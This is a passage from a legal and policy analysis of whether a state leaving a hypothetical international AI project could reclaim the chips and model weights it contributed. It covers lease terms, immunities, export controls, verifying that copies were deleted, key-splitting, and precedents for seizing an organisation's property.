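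A clause can also make the party demanding return pay for it. The 2007 nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and India requires that party to pay fair market value and removal costs before it takes anything away. This rule makes sense when the holder bought the material, but it would make little sense for leased chips. State A could still reasonably pay to transport them.

A notice period of six to twelve months would give the body time to finish a training run and order new hardware. State A should receive full rent until its chips leave, since they lose about $167 million of book value each month. If the body failed to release them on time, it could owe double rent for each month of delay. The UN also pays for late shipments, but too little to discourage a body that would rather keep the chips.

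The weights need a different transition. Hospitals or government departments in other countries might depend on a service that uses them, and those users should not lose it overnight because of an election in State A. The body could keep the right to run existing services for another year but lose the right to train new models from State A's weights as soon as the exit took effect. The other members might insist on an irrevocable licence like ITER's, which would reduce State A's right of return to little more than ownership of weights it already had a copy of.

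### Making the right survive the exit

A return clause is useless if it expires with State A's membership. Section 123 avoids a similar problem by requiring a promise that safeguards will continue as long as the material remains under the other country's control, even if the agreement has ended "for any reason". State A's agreement should likewise provide that its terms on return, payment and confidentiality survive withdrawal and bind any organisation that takes over the body's property.

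The other members could also try to remove the right by amending the charter. Under MacAskill's draft, a two-thirds majority could do so against State A's wishes. The World Bank trust fund has a better rule, because all the donors must agree in writing to amend the shared annexes, including the one on refunds. The charter should authorise the body to make contribution agreements with return clauses. It should also provide that no amendment can alter an existing agreement without the contributor's consent.

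State A would then need a tribunal that could hear a claim against an international organisation, which the 2012 rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration allow. An organisation that agrees to arbitrate under these rules gives up its immunity from the proceedings, but it keeps its immunity from enforcement unless it expressly waives that too. The clause therefore needs both an agreement to arbitrate and an express waiver of immunity from enforcement. Without that waiver, State A could win an award for its chips and still be unable to get a court to enforce it.

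The body might waive immunity for the listed chips and an account set aside to pay compensation, but it is unlikely to do so for everything it owns. The agreement should also require the tribunal to decide quickly, since under straight-line depreciation the chips would have no book value left after two years of litigation.

### Return to the state or to the company?

If the chips are on loan from a company in State A, they should go back to that company. The UN manual defines "loaned equipment" as a third party's equipment that a contributing country uses in a mission and that "will revert to the original owner" when the mission ends or the contributor leaves early. The model agreement has an appendix for listing such items. An AI contribution agreement could include a similar list and let the company collect its chips directly.

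If State A instead bought the chips, or took them and paid compensation, it owned them when it contributed them, so a normal return clause would send them back to State A. The company would have a further claim only if national law or its contract with the government gave it one. Under the American surplus-property rules, title likewise goes back to the federal government, not to whoever owned the land before it.

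Some countries do more for former owners. Under Britain's non-statutory Crichel Down Rules, a government department that no longer needs land it acquired by compulsion should generally offer it back to the former owner at market value. French law lets a former owner ask for expropriated land back if the authorities have not put it to the planned use within five years. Neither rule covers chips or model weights, so a company that hoped to recover its model would need State A to promise its return in writing when it takes the model, with a formula for repaying the compensation.

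State A's new government might prefer to keep the returned assets. If the previous government had promised the company a right to repurchase them, the company could sue in State A's courts, where the body's immunity would not be an obstacle.

### Would the other founders agree to it?

Supporters of a right of return argue that states will join more readily, and contribute more, if they can leave with what they brought. A legislature asked to approve $10 billion of chips for an untried body might well be as wary of long commitments as the IAEA's first suppliers were. The right would also protect small members from a majority that changed the project's purpose after they joined.

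Research on treaty exits gives this argument some support. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) describes an exit clause as a kind of insurance that makes states more willing to commit when the future is uncertain. Kucik and Reinhardt tested a similar idea in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008). They studied national laws that let a government relieve pressure from its own industries by imposing duties on unfairly cheap imports. Countries with such laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs.

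Opponents reply that suspending a tariff promise does much less damage than removing a data centre. They worry most about the largest contributor. MacAskill's plan places half of the computing power on US soil. If the United States had only lent that half, it could threaten to take it back in any dispute over budgets, access or safety rules. The other members might then invest less in the project, or give in each time.

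Helfer also recognises that states can gain influence by threatening to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that states seldom carry out such threats, but a right of return would make the threats more believable because a state would lose less by leaving.

The other objection is that a return could restart a race to build AI. State A might put its chips and weights into a national programme, and the remaining members might relax their own safety rules to stay ahead. This is a serious concern, especially for the joint models, which State A could not easily reproduce. It could buy new chips whether or not it got the old ones back, and it might have kept a copy of its own weights. The founders could therefore allow members to recover what they had contributed while keeping the joint weights inside the body.

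Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) presents a theoretical model in which an escape clause makes a trade agreement easier to reach and more durable, provided that using the clause places some burden on the government that invokes it. Without that burden, governments use it too often. The equivalent for an AI body would be a right of return that took the departing state time or money to exercise. All this research concerns treaty promises, not the recovery of property, so it supports a limited right of return only by analogy.

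### Compromises

The founders could choose from several intermediate terms. The table applies them to State A's chips if it leaves after three years, when their book value is $4 billion.

| Term | What State A receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Return on exit | All the chips | The body loses the computing power at once |
| Return a year after exit | The chips, by then worth $2 billion at book value, and a year's rent if the lease provides for it | The chips are nearly out of date |
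| Cash only | $4 billion | The body has to find the money, and State A may be unable to buy replacements in a shortage |
| Return only if the body breaches the terms | Nothing after an ordinary change of government | State A has to prove the breach |

For chips, a lease that lets the body buy essential hardware at an independent valuation seems better than any of these terms alone. State A would recover either the machines or their market value, and the body could finish its training run. Delaying their return by a year or more would be a poor compromise because the chips would lose much of their value in that time, even though State A's rights would appear to be preserved.

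A right of return that arises only on breach suits the weights better. State A can keep using its own copy, so its main interest is in stopping misuse. A right that arises on misuse protects that interest without letting each new government disrupt everyone else's services.

The founders could slow the largest contributor's withdrawal of its chips by limiting how much of the body's computing power any member could remove in a year. With a limit of 10%, a member that had supplied a tenth of the total could take all its chips at once, while one that had supplied half would need five years, which is as long as the chips are likely to last. The United States would have good reason to oppose such a limit, and under MacAskill's draft it could block one with its 52% of the votes.

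## Can model weights and chips be usefully returned?

State A could win every legal argument and still recover little it can use. Returning a chip transfers it from the body to State A, but returning a copy of the weights leaves the body with its own copy. State A has also probably had a copy all along.

### What "getting the model back" could mean

A government that asks for its model back could have any of four aims, and each needs a different remedy.

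| Aim | What State A needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model again | A copy of the weights, and chips to run it | Usually none for the weights, if State A kept a copy |
| Be the only user | Deletion of every other copy | Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone |
| Stop the body from using it | An end to the body's licence, or control of the keys or machines | The body may already depend on the model |
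| Obtain later improvements | Copies of the models the body trained afterwards | The body will probably own them |

Even the first aim can fail for lack of hardware. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, lists the ability to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership, so a state that left with a complete model might have trouble buying chips for it. If it then trained a very large model (above 10²⁷ computing operations) without permission, it would lose its good standing, and the members would cut it off from AI-related trade.

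Exclusive use is much harder to regain. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI models reveal personal data, treats sharing weights as a release that cannot be withdrawn, even if the owner shares them with only one known partner. The partner can run any number of queries and inspect the model itself, while a customer of an online service sees only the answers. If State A had kept the weights on its own servers and let the body send queries, it could have ended that access within minutes.

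The fourth aim may matter most to a government leaving after three years, because by then its original model would probably be far behind the body's newest one.

### Which legal rights attach to weights?

No single property right covers a trained model. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), copyright covers human-written code, patents cover eligible methods, and trade secret law covers weights.

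*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, but weights are billions of numbers set by an automated training process, not chosen by a person. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could answer that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read it either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code derives from text a programmer wrote, while weights do not. Their argument is persuasive but untested. If it is right, State A could not use copyright against a stranger who found a copy of its model and ran it.

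Returning model weights could infringe other people's copyright. Models sometimes memorise passages from the books and articles they train on, and the US Copyright Office considers anything contained in the weights to be a fixed copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that the Office cited no case for this view. But if a model contains such a copy, anyone who copies the model, for example by downloading it to a company server, may infringe the author's rights. The international body might then infringe by sending the weights back to the state, though not by deleting them.

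Trade secret law fits weights better. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that federal law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. State A could share weights with eight other governments and keep this protection, as long as all eight promised confidentiality and none let the weights become public.

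The think tank LawAI notes, citing a 1984 Supreme Court decision, that a trade secret can also count as property under the Takings Clause. If State A were the United States and had contributed a company's secret weights without the company's consent, the company might have a claim for compensation. That claim would be against the US government and would not bring the weights back.

A contract can forbid uses that copyright would allow, but it binds only those who agreed to it. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that ban copying material copyright doesn't protect. State A would be in a stronger position than a company, because this doctrine limits claims under the law of individual US states and should not defeat a treaty promise between governments. The charter could also require each member to impose the same limits on companies in its territory.

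Meta lost control of its Llama model once enough people had copies. In March 2023 it began sending takedown notices over unofficial copies online, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Fewer parties would hold copies of an international body's model, and their identities would be better known, so a breach would be easier to trace. But a tribunal could do little about a copy that had reached the public.

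### Export controls and secrecy

Export law could block a return that the body and State A had both agreed to. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that it was still legally in effect. On 19 November 2026 a new rule removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

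The US government can still restrict individual models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic cut off all users in response. The department later withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, since the user never sees the weights. But access to the weights themselves is probably a "release" of technology, which can count as an export even inside the United States. A similar letter, sent the day before the planned transfer, could therefore stop a data centre in California from returning State A's weights, though the legal basis for such letters is in doubt.

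If State A classified the weights as secret before sharing them, the other members' duties would depend on the security agreements under which they received the weights. Forethought includes the Five Eyes countries (the United States and four others) among the founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Such an arrangement could still restrict who sees the weights after State A left, but it would not remove them from a partner that already had them.

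### Who could claim the models that came afterwards?

After three years, the body would probably be using descendants of State A's model. It could have made them by continuing to train State A's model, gradually changing its weights, or by training a separate model on the answers State A's model gave. The second method, called distillation, copies much of a model's behaviour without copying any of its weights.

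Copyright owners normally have rights over adaptations of their work, but if the original weights have no copyright, State A's claim to a further-trained model would have to come from its contribution agreement. Commercial practice favours the party that does the later training. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, whoever modifies the model owns the modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. MacAskill's draft treats ownership in much the same way, so without a specific term State A would probably have no title to models trained from its weights. At best, it would have a claim for payment if the body had used the weights beyond what the agreement allowed.

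The parties might agree to divide ownership in proportion to the computing each had used for training. If State A had used 10²⁶ operations to train the original model and the body had used another 10²⁵ to train it further, State A would have supplied about 91% of the total. This share is easy to calculate from accurate records, but it is a poor guide to value because a short final stage of training can make a mediocre model very useful.

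State A would also have to prove that a later model was derived from the weights it contributed. The cryptographic hash in its contribution agreement would identify only the original file, so State A would need the body's training logs and saved intermediate versions to trace the later model.

Distilled models are even harder to claim. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by distilling ChatGPT's outputs. According to Mondaq, R1 reportedly took about $6 million of additional training compute, while GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the first figure covers only additional training compute and the second covers a whole development programme. Still, a body that had to delete State A's weights could cheaply distil the model first, so a duty to delete would need to cover distilled models too.

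The Center for Data Innovation (2026) considers existing US law on computer fraud and trade secrets probably too weak to stop large-scale, state-backed distillation. It reported in July 2026 that a House committee had unanimously advanced a bill on AI model theft. The version introduced in April defines a "closed-source" model partly as one whose owner does not willingly share key technical information such as the weights. If the final law protected only closed-source models, State A's model might not qualify once State A had given the weights to an international body.

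State A could also use distillation. During its notice period, it could ask the newest joint model millions of questions and train a national model on the answers. The other members would probably limit State A's queries or forbid it to train on the outputs.

### Can anyone prove that the body has deleted its copies?

Confidentiality agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy all copies when the relationship ends. State A could ask for the same terms, have the body's director certify the deletion, and claim compensation if a copy turned up later. But current methods could not prove that no copy was left. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a memory card.

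Most of the relevant research concerns the related problem of machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. State A would need something like it to remove its contribution from a descendant model without destroying that model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) reconstructs language models from a record of their training, leaving out the deleted text, and uses hashes to check the result. Its claim covers only the store of training data it edited, not backups, caches, saved checkpoints or other copies.

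*ZK-APEX* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the owner of a device prove that it applied the unlearning procedure correctly without revealing the model's weights. The proof does not show that the owner deleted the earlier model, and an archived copy may remain on the device. The paper does not address this problem because secure deletion often requires trusted hardware.

State A could not settle the matter by querying the model either. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) concludes that if a model is trained by gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of adjusting weights, its outputs cannot show that data are gone. An edit can pass every output test while the information stays in the model's earlier layers. The experiments did not include language models, but nothing in the paper suggests that such models would be easier to check.

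Research on verifying AI treaties is more useful to State A because it deals with what data centres do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run and whether the results of a model evaluation are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers checks built into chips, taps on network cables, rerunning part of a computation to check it against the operator's declaration, and whistleblower programmes. Together, such checks might show that the body's declared data centres had stopped training on State A's weights. They would do little to detect a copy stored offline or a small service running on undeclared chips.

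Trusted hardware would help only if the host could not break into it. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which State B would have for every server on its territory.

State A can therefore get good evidence that the body has stopped large-scale use, and a legal claim if the body lied. It should not give up much in exchange for a promise that every copy is gone.

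### Splitting the key among the founders

MacAskill's plan is meant to control copies of the weights before a dispute begins. If it is technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founding members. Two thirds of them, or six if there are nine founders, would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model.

The project could encrypt the weights with one key and turn that key into nine shares using threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any six shares would rebuild the key, while five would reveal nothing about it.

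In a smaller case, suppose three members split a key, the number 7, so that any two of them can rebuild it. All sums wrap from 10 back to 0, so 12 becomes 1 and 22 becomes 0.

1. The person setting up the system picks a random number, say 5, and uses the line 7 + 5x.
2. Member 1 gets the value at x = 1, which is 12, or 1 on the clock. Member 2 gets 17, or 6. Member 3 gets 22, or 0.
3. Members 1 and 2 compare shares. The value rises by 5 from the first share to the second, so the slope is 5. They step back once from member 1's share to x = 0 and get 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock.

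Member 1 knows only that the key plus the slope equals 1 on the clock. Every key from 0 to 10 fits some slope, so Member 1 can't rule out any key. If recovering the key required six of nine founders, the line would be replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine. A real key would have dozens of digits.

This arrangement weakens any right State A has to the joint weights. State A would leave with one share and an encrypted file, which it could open only with the help of five other founders. It could not stop the others from unlocking the model unless three more founders also refused to cooperate, since any six of the remaining eight would be enough.

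State A would, however, be in a stronger position if it wanted the model deleted. If four of the nine founders destroyed their shares of the key, the remaining five could not rebuild it, however many encrypted copies of the model existed. State A could destroy its own share, so it would have to trust only three other governments to destroy theirs. But any four founders could also ruin a model that all nine had paid for, unless the project kept a backup of the key, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it.

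Encrypting a model's weights and splitting the key into shares mainly protects the weights in storage. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the servers may then be able to copy it. If anyone has saved the rebuilt key or the decrypted weights, destroying the key shares will not end their access to the model.

The body could better protect the original contribution by encrypting State A's weights a second time, with a key that only State A holds. The body would then need State A's cooperation each time it loaded the model, and State A could withhold the key after leaving. The other founders would worry that State A might also withhold the key during an ordinary budget dispute. They could ask a neutral custodian to hold it instead and release it for as long as State A was a member.

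### Who can switch the machines off?

Under MacAskill's plan, the leaders of every founding member would also have access to the data centres' kill switches. The plan leaves open whether one founder could shut down a data centre alone, which matters a great deal to a departing state.

If one founder can trigger a shutdown switch alone, State A could stop the body's work on the $5 billion of chips in State B without recovering any of them. But any of the other eight founders could do the same to the $5 billion of chips in State A. State A might then possess the chips, and even hold title to them, but be unable to run them. Letting any founder trigger a switch also creates a risk of accidental shutdowns. If each of nine founders had an independent 1% chance of triggering a switch by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one shutdown would be about 8.6%.

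If six founders had to agree, accidents would be rarer, but State A could no longer stop the body. The remaining eight founders could still switch off the chips in State A. This rule would protect the project against a large host that tried to take it over, but would do little for a departing host.

The design of the switch also affects what State A could do with chips it took away. A switch that cuts power to a building would not affect chips that had left it, but a lock inside the chips would still work, so State A would need the other founders to remove it before the chips were worth collecting.

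### Putting returned chips back to work

Physically returning chips achieves more than returning weights, because the body cannot keep a copy of a chip. However, old chips lose book value and do less work per unit of electricity than new ones. A state with plenty of power might still run them profitably. If its power supply is limited, it may do better to sell them and use the electricity for newer chips.

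Chips also depend on the site around them. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 AI chips in one liquid-cooled rack. If State A owns the chips but the body owns the racks, cooling and network, State A would recover components rather than a working cluster. To use the chips, it would need either the rest of the equipment or a similar site of its own.

State A would need a lot of electricity to run the returned chips. Suppose each chip costs $40,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. State A's $5 billion of chips in State B would then be 125,000 chips needing almost 190 megawatts. If State A had no spare site, it might have to wait years for a grid connection while the chips aged in a warehouse. It might do better to leave the chips where they are and charge rent, or exchange them for chips the body owns in State A.

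Moving the chips may also require permission from a third country. State B can promise to let them leave, but US export controls can apply to advanced chips anywhere in the world, including many made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced its latest rule on 15 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to, or transferred within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States.

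If Brazil joined the body and later asked for its chips back from a data centre in Germany, it would therefore probably need an American licence. It might need one even for chips already in Brazil, because handing them over to the Brazilian government could count as a transfer within the country. None of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan is among the five countries, but later members could be. If the United States still belonged to the body, it could use the licence requirement to delay a return it opposed.

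When it joined, State A could not assume that today's export rules would still apply when it withdrew. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the US government published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, abandoned it in May and relaxed its policy on some advanced chips in January 2026. The November rule then tightened the controls again. Penalties for moving equipment without permission can be heavy. In February 2026, the American company Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports of chip-making equipment. A shipping company is therefore unlikely to move State A's chips without a licence, even if a tribunal has ordered their return.

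## Could a later government seize assets on its own territory?

State A's laboratory and half of its chips never left the country, so its police could occupy the data centre within hours, and the body has no army to stop them. But State A's own law might not let the government take the property, and international law might forbid the seizure even if domestic law allowed it. A government can owe the owner compensation even when its own legislature and courts have approved the seizure.

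### What protects the body in American law

Suppose again that State A is the United States and that it gave the chips outright. Withdrawal would not give any official the power to take the body's property, so the government would need separate authority, and it would first have to deal with the body's immunities.

An organisation's premises and property are normally inviolable, which means that the host's officials may not enter or seize them without its consent. In the United States, much of this protection comes from a 1945 statute, codified in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, which makes a designated organisation's property immune from search and confiscation and its archives inviolable. The president designates the organisations and may revoke a designation for abuse or "for any other reason, at any time". The code lists 11 revocations, but all of them seem to concern bodies that had closed,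 finished their work or been replaced, so they are poor precedents for a seizure. If the United States withdrew from an AI body, the body might lose its protection even without a revocation, because the statute covers only organisations in which the United States participates. Congress had to make special provision for the European Space Agency, which the United States has never joined. Revoking a designation would not end any immunities that the body had under its charter or another treaty.

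### Where a president could look for authority

Revocation would remove an obstacle, but the president would still need a law that allowed the seizure. The safest basis would be a new act of Congress, like the one passed in April 2024 that authorised the president to confiscate Russian state assets in the United States for Ukraine's benefit. The government had frozen such assets in 2022, but Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said at the time that American law did not permit it to seize them. A president whose party controlled Congress might get a similar act for the AI body's chips, but one who had left the body over Congress's objections could not count on it.

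Without a new act, the president would probably turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat, the president may block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Nobody may then deal in the property without a licence, but the owner keeps title. The act allows confiscation only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, and only against those the president finds to have taken part. George W. Bush used this power against Iraqi state funds in March 2003. A research body run by American allies would be very unlikely to meet these conditions.

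A freeze could still do great damage. After three years, the $5 billion of chips in State A have a book value of $2 billion, which falls by another $1 billion a year and would reach zero by the end of a two-year freeze.

Government lawyers might argue that the president could also use the frozen chips, because the act includes a power to "direct and compel" the use of property. They could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president order banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets. But that order carried out a settlement with Iran, sent much of the money back to it, and did not make the United States the owner of the assets.

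Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government could obtain computing time more easily than ownership of the assets. The act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before those of other customers. If an American company ran the data centre for the body, the government could try to order computing from that company and have its work run before the body's training runs. The original act also allowed the president to requisition equipment, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant, in return for fair payment, if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. That law was written for factories and mines, and it would be awkward to apply to a data centre full of another organisation's chips.

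Eminent domain lets a government take, or "condemn", property for public use, but it must compensate the owner. General federal law lets officials condemn land for purposes that Congress has authorised and funded, which might cover the laboratory. Chips are movable goods, so the government would probably need a specific statute to condemn them. Compensation is normally the market value on the day of the taking. If a shortage had raised the price of the domestic chips from $2 billion to $4 billion, State A would have to pay $4 billion for chips it had originally contributed.

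The body might not be entitled to that compensation under the Constitution, because the Takings Clause refers to "private property". The Supreme Court has applied the clause to the property of American states and cities, but it has not settled whether an international organisation can rely on it. A promise of compensation in the contribution agreement would be safer.

A president without statutory authority would have to claim inherent power, as Truman did unsuccessfully when he seized the steel mills. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) reads *Dames & Moore* as suggesting that Congress must restrict a foreign policy action quite specifically before judges will treat it as forbidden. The 1945 statute's ban on confiscation looks specific enough while the body's designation lasts. After the president revoked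 the designation, the government could argue that Congress had neither authorized nor forbidden the seizure.

A president would struggle to argue that Congress's silence permits such a seizure. Courts may treat years of inaction by Congress as acceptance of a presidential practice, but presidents have no established record of taking international organisations' property on their own authority. The closer precedent is the steel seizure case, which Truman lost.

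### Can one Congress protect the body from the next?

The Congress that approved membership could not completely prevent a later Congress from seizing the chips. Treaties and federal statutes have equal rank in American courts, and if they conflict, judges apply the later one. The Supreme Court established this in the 1880s, in cases that included a challenge to a tax on arriving passengers. A new statute ordering the seizure would therefore prevail in court over an older charter that forbade it.

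Judges expect Congress to be clear when it overrides a treaty. In 1987 Congress made it unlawful for the Palestine Liberation Organization to keep an office in the United States, and the Justice Department sued to close its observer mission to the United Nations in New York. A federal judge refused to order the closure in 1988. The United States had promised in its headquarters agreement with the UN to let such missions operate, and he found that Congress had not clearly said it meant to break that promise. A seizure statute that referred to "foreign-controlled computing facilities" might fail in the same way unless it also named the AI body and its treaty.

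One Congress generally cannot bind the next, so a law providing that no later government may take back the chips would last only until a later Congress repealed it. But repealing a law does not by itself undo what the government did under it, so the body would not lose its title merely because Congress repealed the law that authorised the gift. *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) illustrates this. Georgia's legislature sold a huge tract of land in 1795 after speculators had bribed most of its members, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Supreme Court held that innocent later buyers kept their land. The decision relied partly on a constitutional rule that binds only the states, so it would not stop Congress from taking the chips.

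Contracts also give the body a claim, though only for money. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising accounting treatment that made the combined banks look adequately funded. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and several banks that had relied on it failed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled by seven to two that Congress could change the rules, but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

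The government can sometimes avoid liability if a law that applies to everyone happens to prevent it from keeping a contract. A statute aimed at one organisation's chips would be hard to defend as a general law. But the body might struggle to bring its claim, because the federal court that hears large contract claims against the government normally cannot hear claims that depend on a treaty. The contribution agreement should therefore include a promise of payment that counts as an ordinary contract under American law, and the government's consent to be sued on it.

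Some countries give less protection. In 1964 the House of Lords held that Britain owed compensation for oil installations its forces had destroyed in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Parliament retroactively cancelled the right to compensation the following year. European human rights law would make that harder today, but a founder worried about British data centres would be unwise to rely only on a British promise.

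### How long a host's duties last

A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse the breach of a treaty, as Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states. Congress could therefore make the seizure lawful in American courts, but it would still be unlawful between the United States and the other members.

The host's relevant promises are often in a headquarters agreement, a separate treaty that guarantees an organisation secure premises and immunities. Leaving the charter does not automatically end that agreement. A host need not be a member of the organisation. Switzerland hosted the UN in Geneva for more than half a century before joining it in 2002.

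The best guidance on ending such an arrangement comes from a dispute over a WHO office in Alexandria. After Egypt's peace talks with Israel at Camp David, other countries in the region wanted to move the office to Amman, in Jordan. Egypt's 1951 agreement with the WHO let either side request a revision and, if a year of talks failed, end the agreement on two years' notice. WHO members disagreed about whether this clause applied to moving the office.

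The International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980) left that disagreement unresolved. By 12 votes to 1, the Court advised that the WHO and Egypt had duties in either case because Egypt was the WHO's host. They had to consult in good faith about the conditions of any move and, if the WHO decided to go, negotiate an orderly transfer with as little harm as possible to the WHO's work and Egypt's interests. Whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice. The Court set no fixed period but pointed to the terms of other host agreements and to the twelve months' notice in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention.

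This opinion applies to State A only by analogy. It concerned an organisation that might leave its host country, and Egypt had neither left the WHO nor tried to keep the organisation's property. But the Court based the duties on the relationship between a host and an organisation, and that relationship continues as long as the body has a data centre in State A. Seizing the assets there immediately after withdrawal would breach those duties.

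The opinion would still allow State A to end the arrangement and ask the body to remove its equipment, after proper consultation and notice. If the headquarters agreement copied Egypt's clause, the process could take three years. The chips would then be six years old, past their five-year book life.

### Nicaragua takes over an office

Nicaragua followed none of these steps. In November 2021 it gave notice that it was leaving the Organization of American States (OAS), the main political organisation of the Americas. The OAS charter requires two years' notice, but on 24 April 2022 Nicaragua's foreign minister declared the exit complete, and police occupied the OAS office in Managua. They removed equipment in two trucks and two vans, according to Impunity Observer's *Daniel Ortega Expels OAS, Cements Dictatorship* (2022).

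Two days later, as Lopez reported for Reuters, Vice President Rosario Murillo announced that the property had become a "public utility" and would pass to the state. Confidencial's *OAS demands restitution of its expropriated offices in Nicaragua* reports that the OAS rented the building and that the government planned to turn it into a "Museum of Infamy".

Verfassungsblog's *Nicaragua's OAS Raid and the Inter-American System* (2022) calls the raid a clear violation of Article 133 of the OAS Charter, which guarantees the organisation the immunities it needs. A departing member remains bound by the charter until its exit takes effect, and Nicaragua could not shorten the two-year notice period by announcing that it had already left. This argument would not have applied if the police had come in December 2023, after the exit. The OAS would then have had to rely on another promise, such as a headquarters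 agreement still in force. The drafters of an AI charter could close this gap by making the body's immunities last until it has removed its property.

In May 2022 the OAS Permanent Council demanded the return of the premises. Twenty-nine of its 34 delegations voted in favour, three abstained and two were absent. The resolution put diplomatic pressure on Nicaragua, but the council could not enforce it.

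The police in Managua also took the office's files. The data on the servers in State A's data centre could be worth more than the chips, because it might include the body's newest model. If the weights were unencrypted, or the machines were running when the police arrived, State A could copy a model that it had never owned and that the other members had meant to keep from it.

### What State A would owe

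A state that breaks an international obligation must stop the breach and repair the harm. In the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1928, which arose from Poland's taking of a German-owned nitrate plant, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation should as far as possible wipe out all the consequences of the unlawful act. The state must return the property if it can and compensate for any remaining loss.

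State A would have to compensate the body as well as return the chips. If it seized them at a book value of $2 billion and returned them two years later, they might be worthless, and it would then owe about $2 billion for the lost value. The body could also claim for the work it had been unable to do, as long as it did not count the same loss twice. If State A had copied a model, the harm would be harder to remedy, because the body could not verify that State A had deleted its copy.

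State A might try to justify the seizure as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another party meet its obligations. It could argue, for example, that the body had unlawfully denied it access to the models. A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations, which are not a treaty, also rule out countermeasures that breach the inviolability of an organisation's premises or archives. On this view, State A could withhold a payment but could not send police into the body's premises to seize the assets.

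The other members could take countermeasures of their own, such as suspending trade benefits they owed to State A. Their best leverage may be money the body has not yet paid State A. If the charter provided for a buy-out at book value, State A's 40% share would be worth $24 billion in the earlier example, twelve times the book value of the chips on its soil. The body could deduct the value of the chips and withhold further instalments until State A complied. The members would not have this leverage if the charter gave departing members nothing.

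No court would automatically have jurisdiction over the dispute. Another member could sue State A at the International Court of Justice, but only if both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the body itself could not sue there. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Authorized UN bodies and agencies can request an advisory opinion from the Court, but an AI body outside the UN system would need an arbitration clause.

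Even the UN has found such opinions hard to enforce. In October 2025 the International Court of Justice (2025) advised by ten votes to one that Israel must fully respect the inviolability of UN premises, including those of UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned Israel's prime minister in a January 2026 letter that he could take the matter back to the Court if Israel did not return seized property and repeal its laws against the agency, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to World Court*.

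On 25 August 2026 Israel seized UNRWA installations in East Jerusalem. The Israeli government cited the involvement of agency employees in terrorism and in the attacks of 7 October 2023, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Diplomatic coalition condemns alleged breach of UN protections in East Jerusalem* (2026) reported that fourteen countries and the European Union condemned the action. A determined host can evidently take a site despite a ruling against it and considerable diplomatic protest.

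### Chips at home and in State B

State A's position depends on where the chips are and whether it kept title to them.

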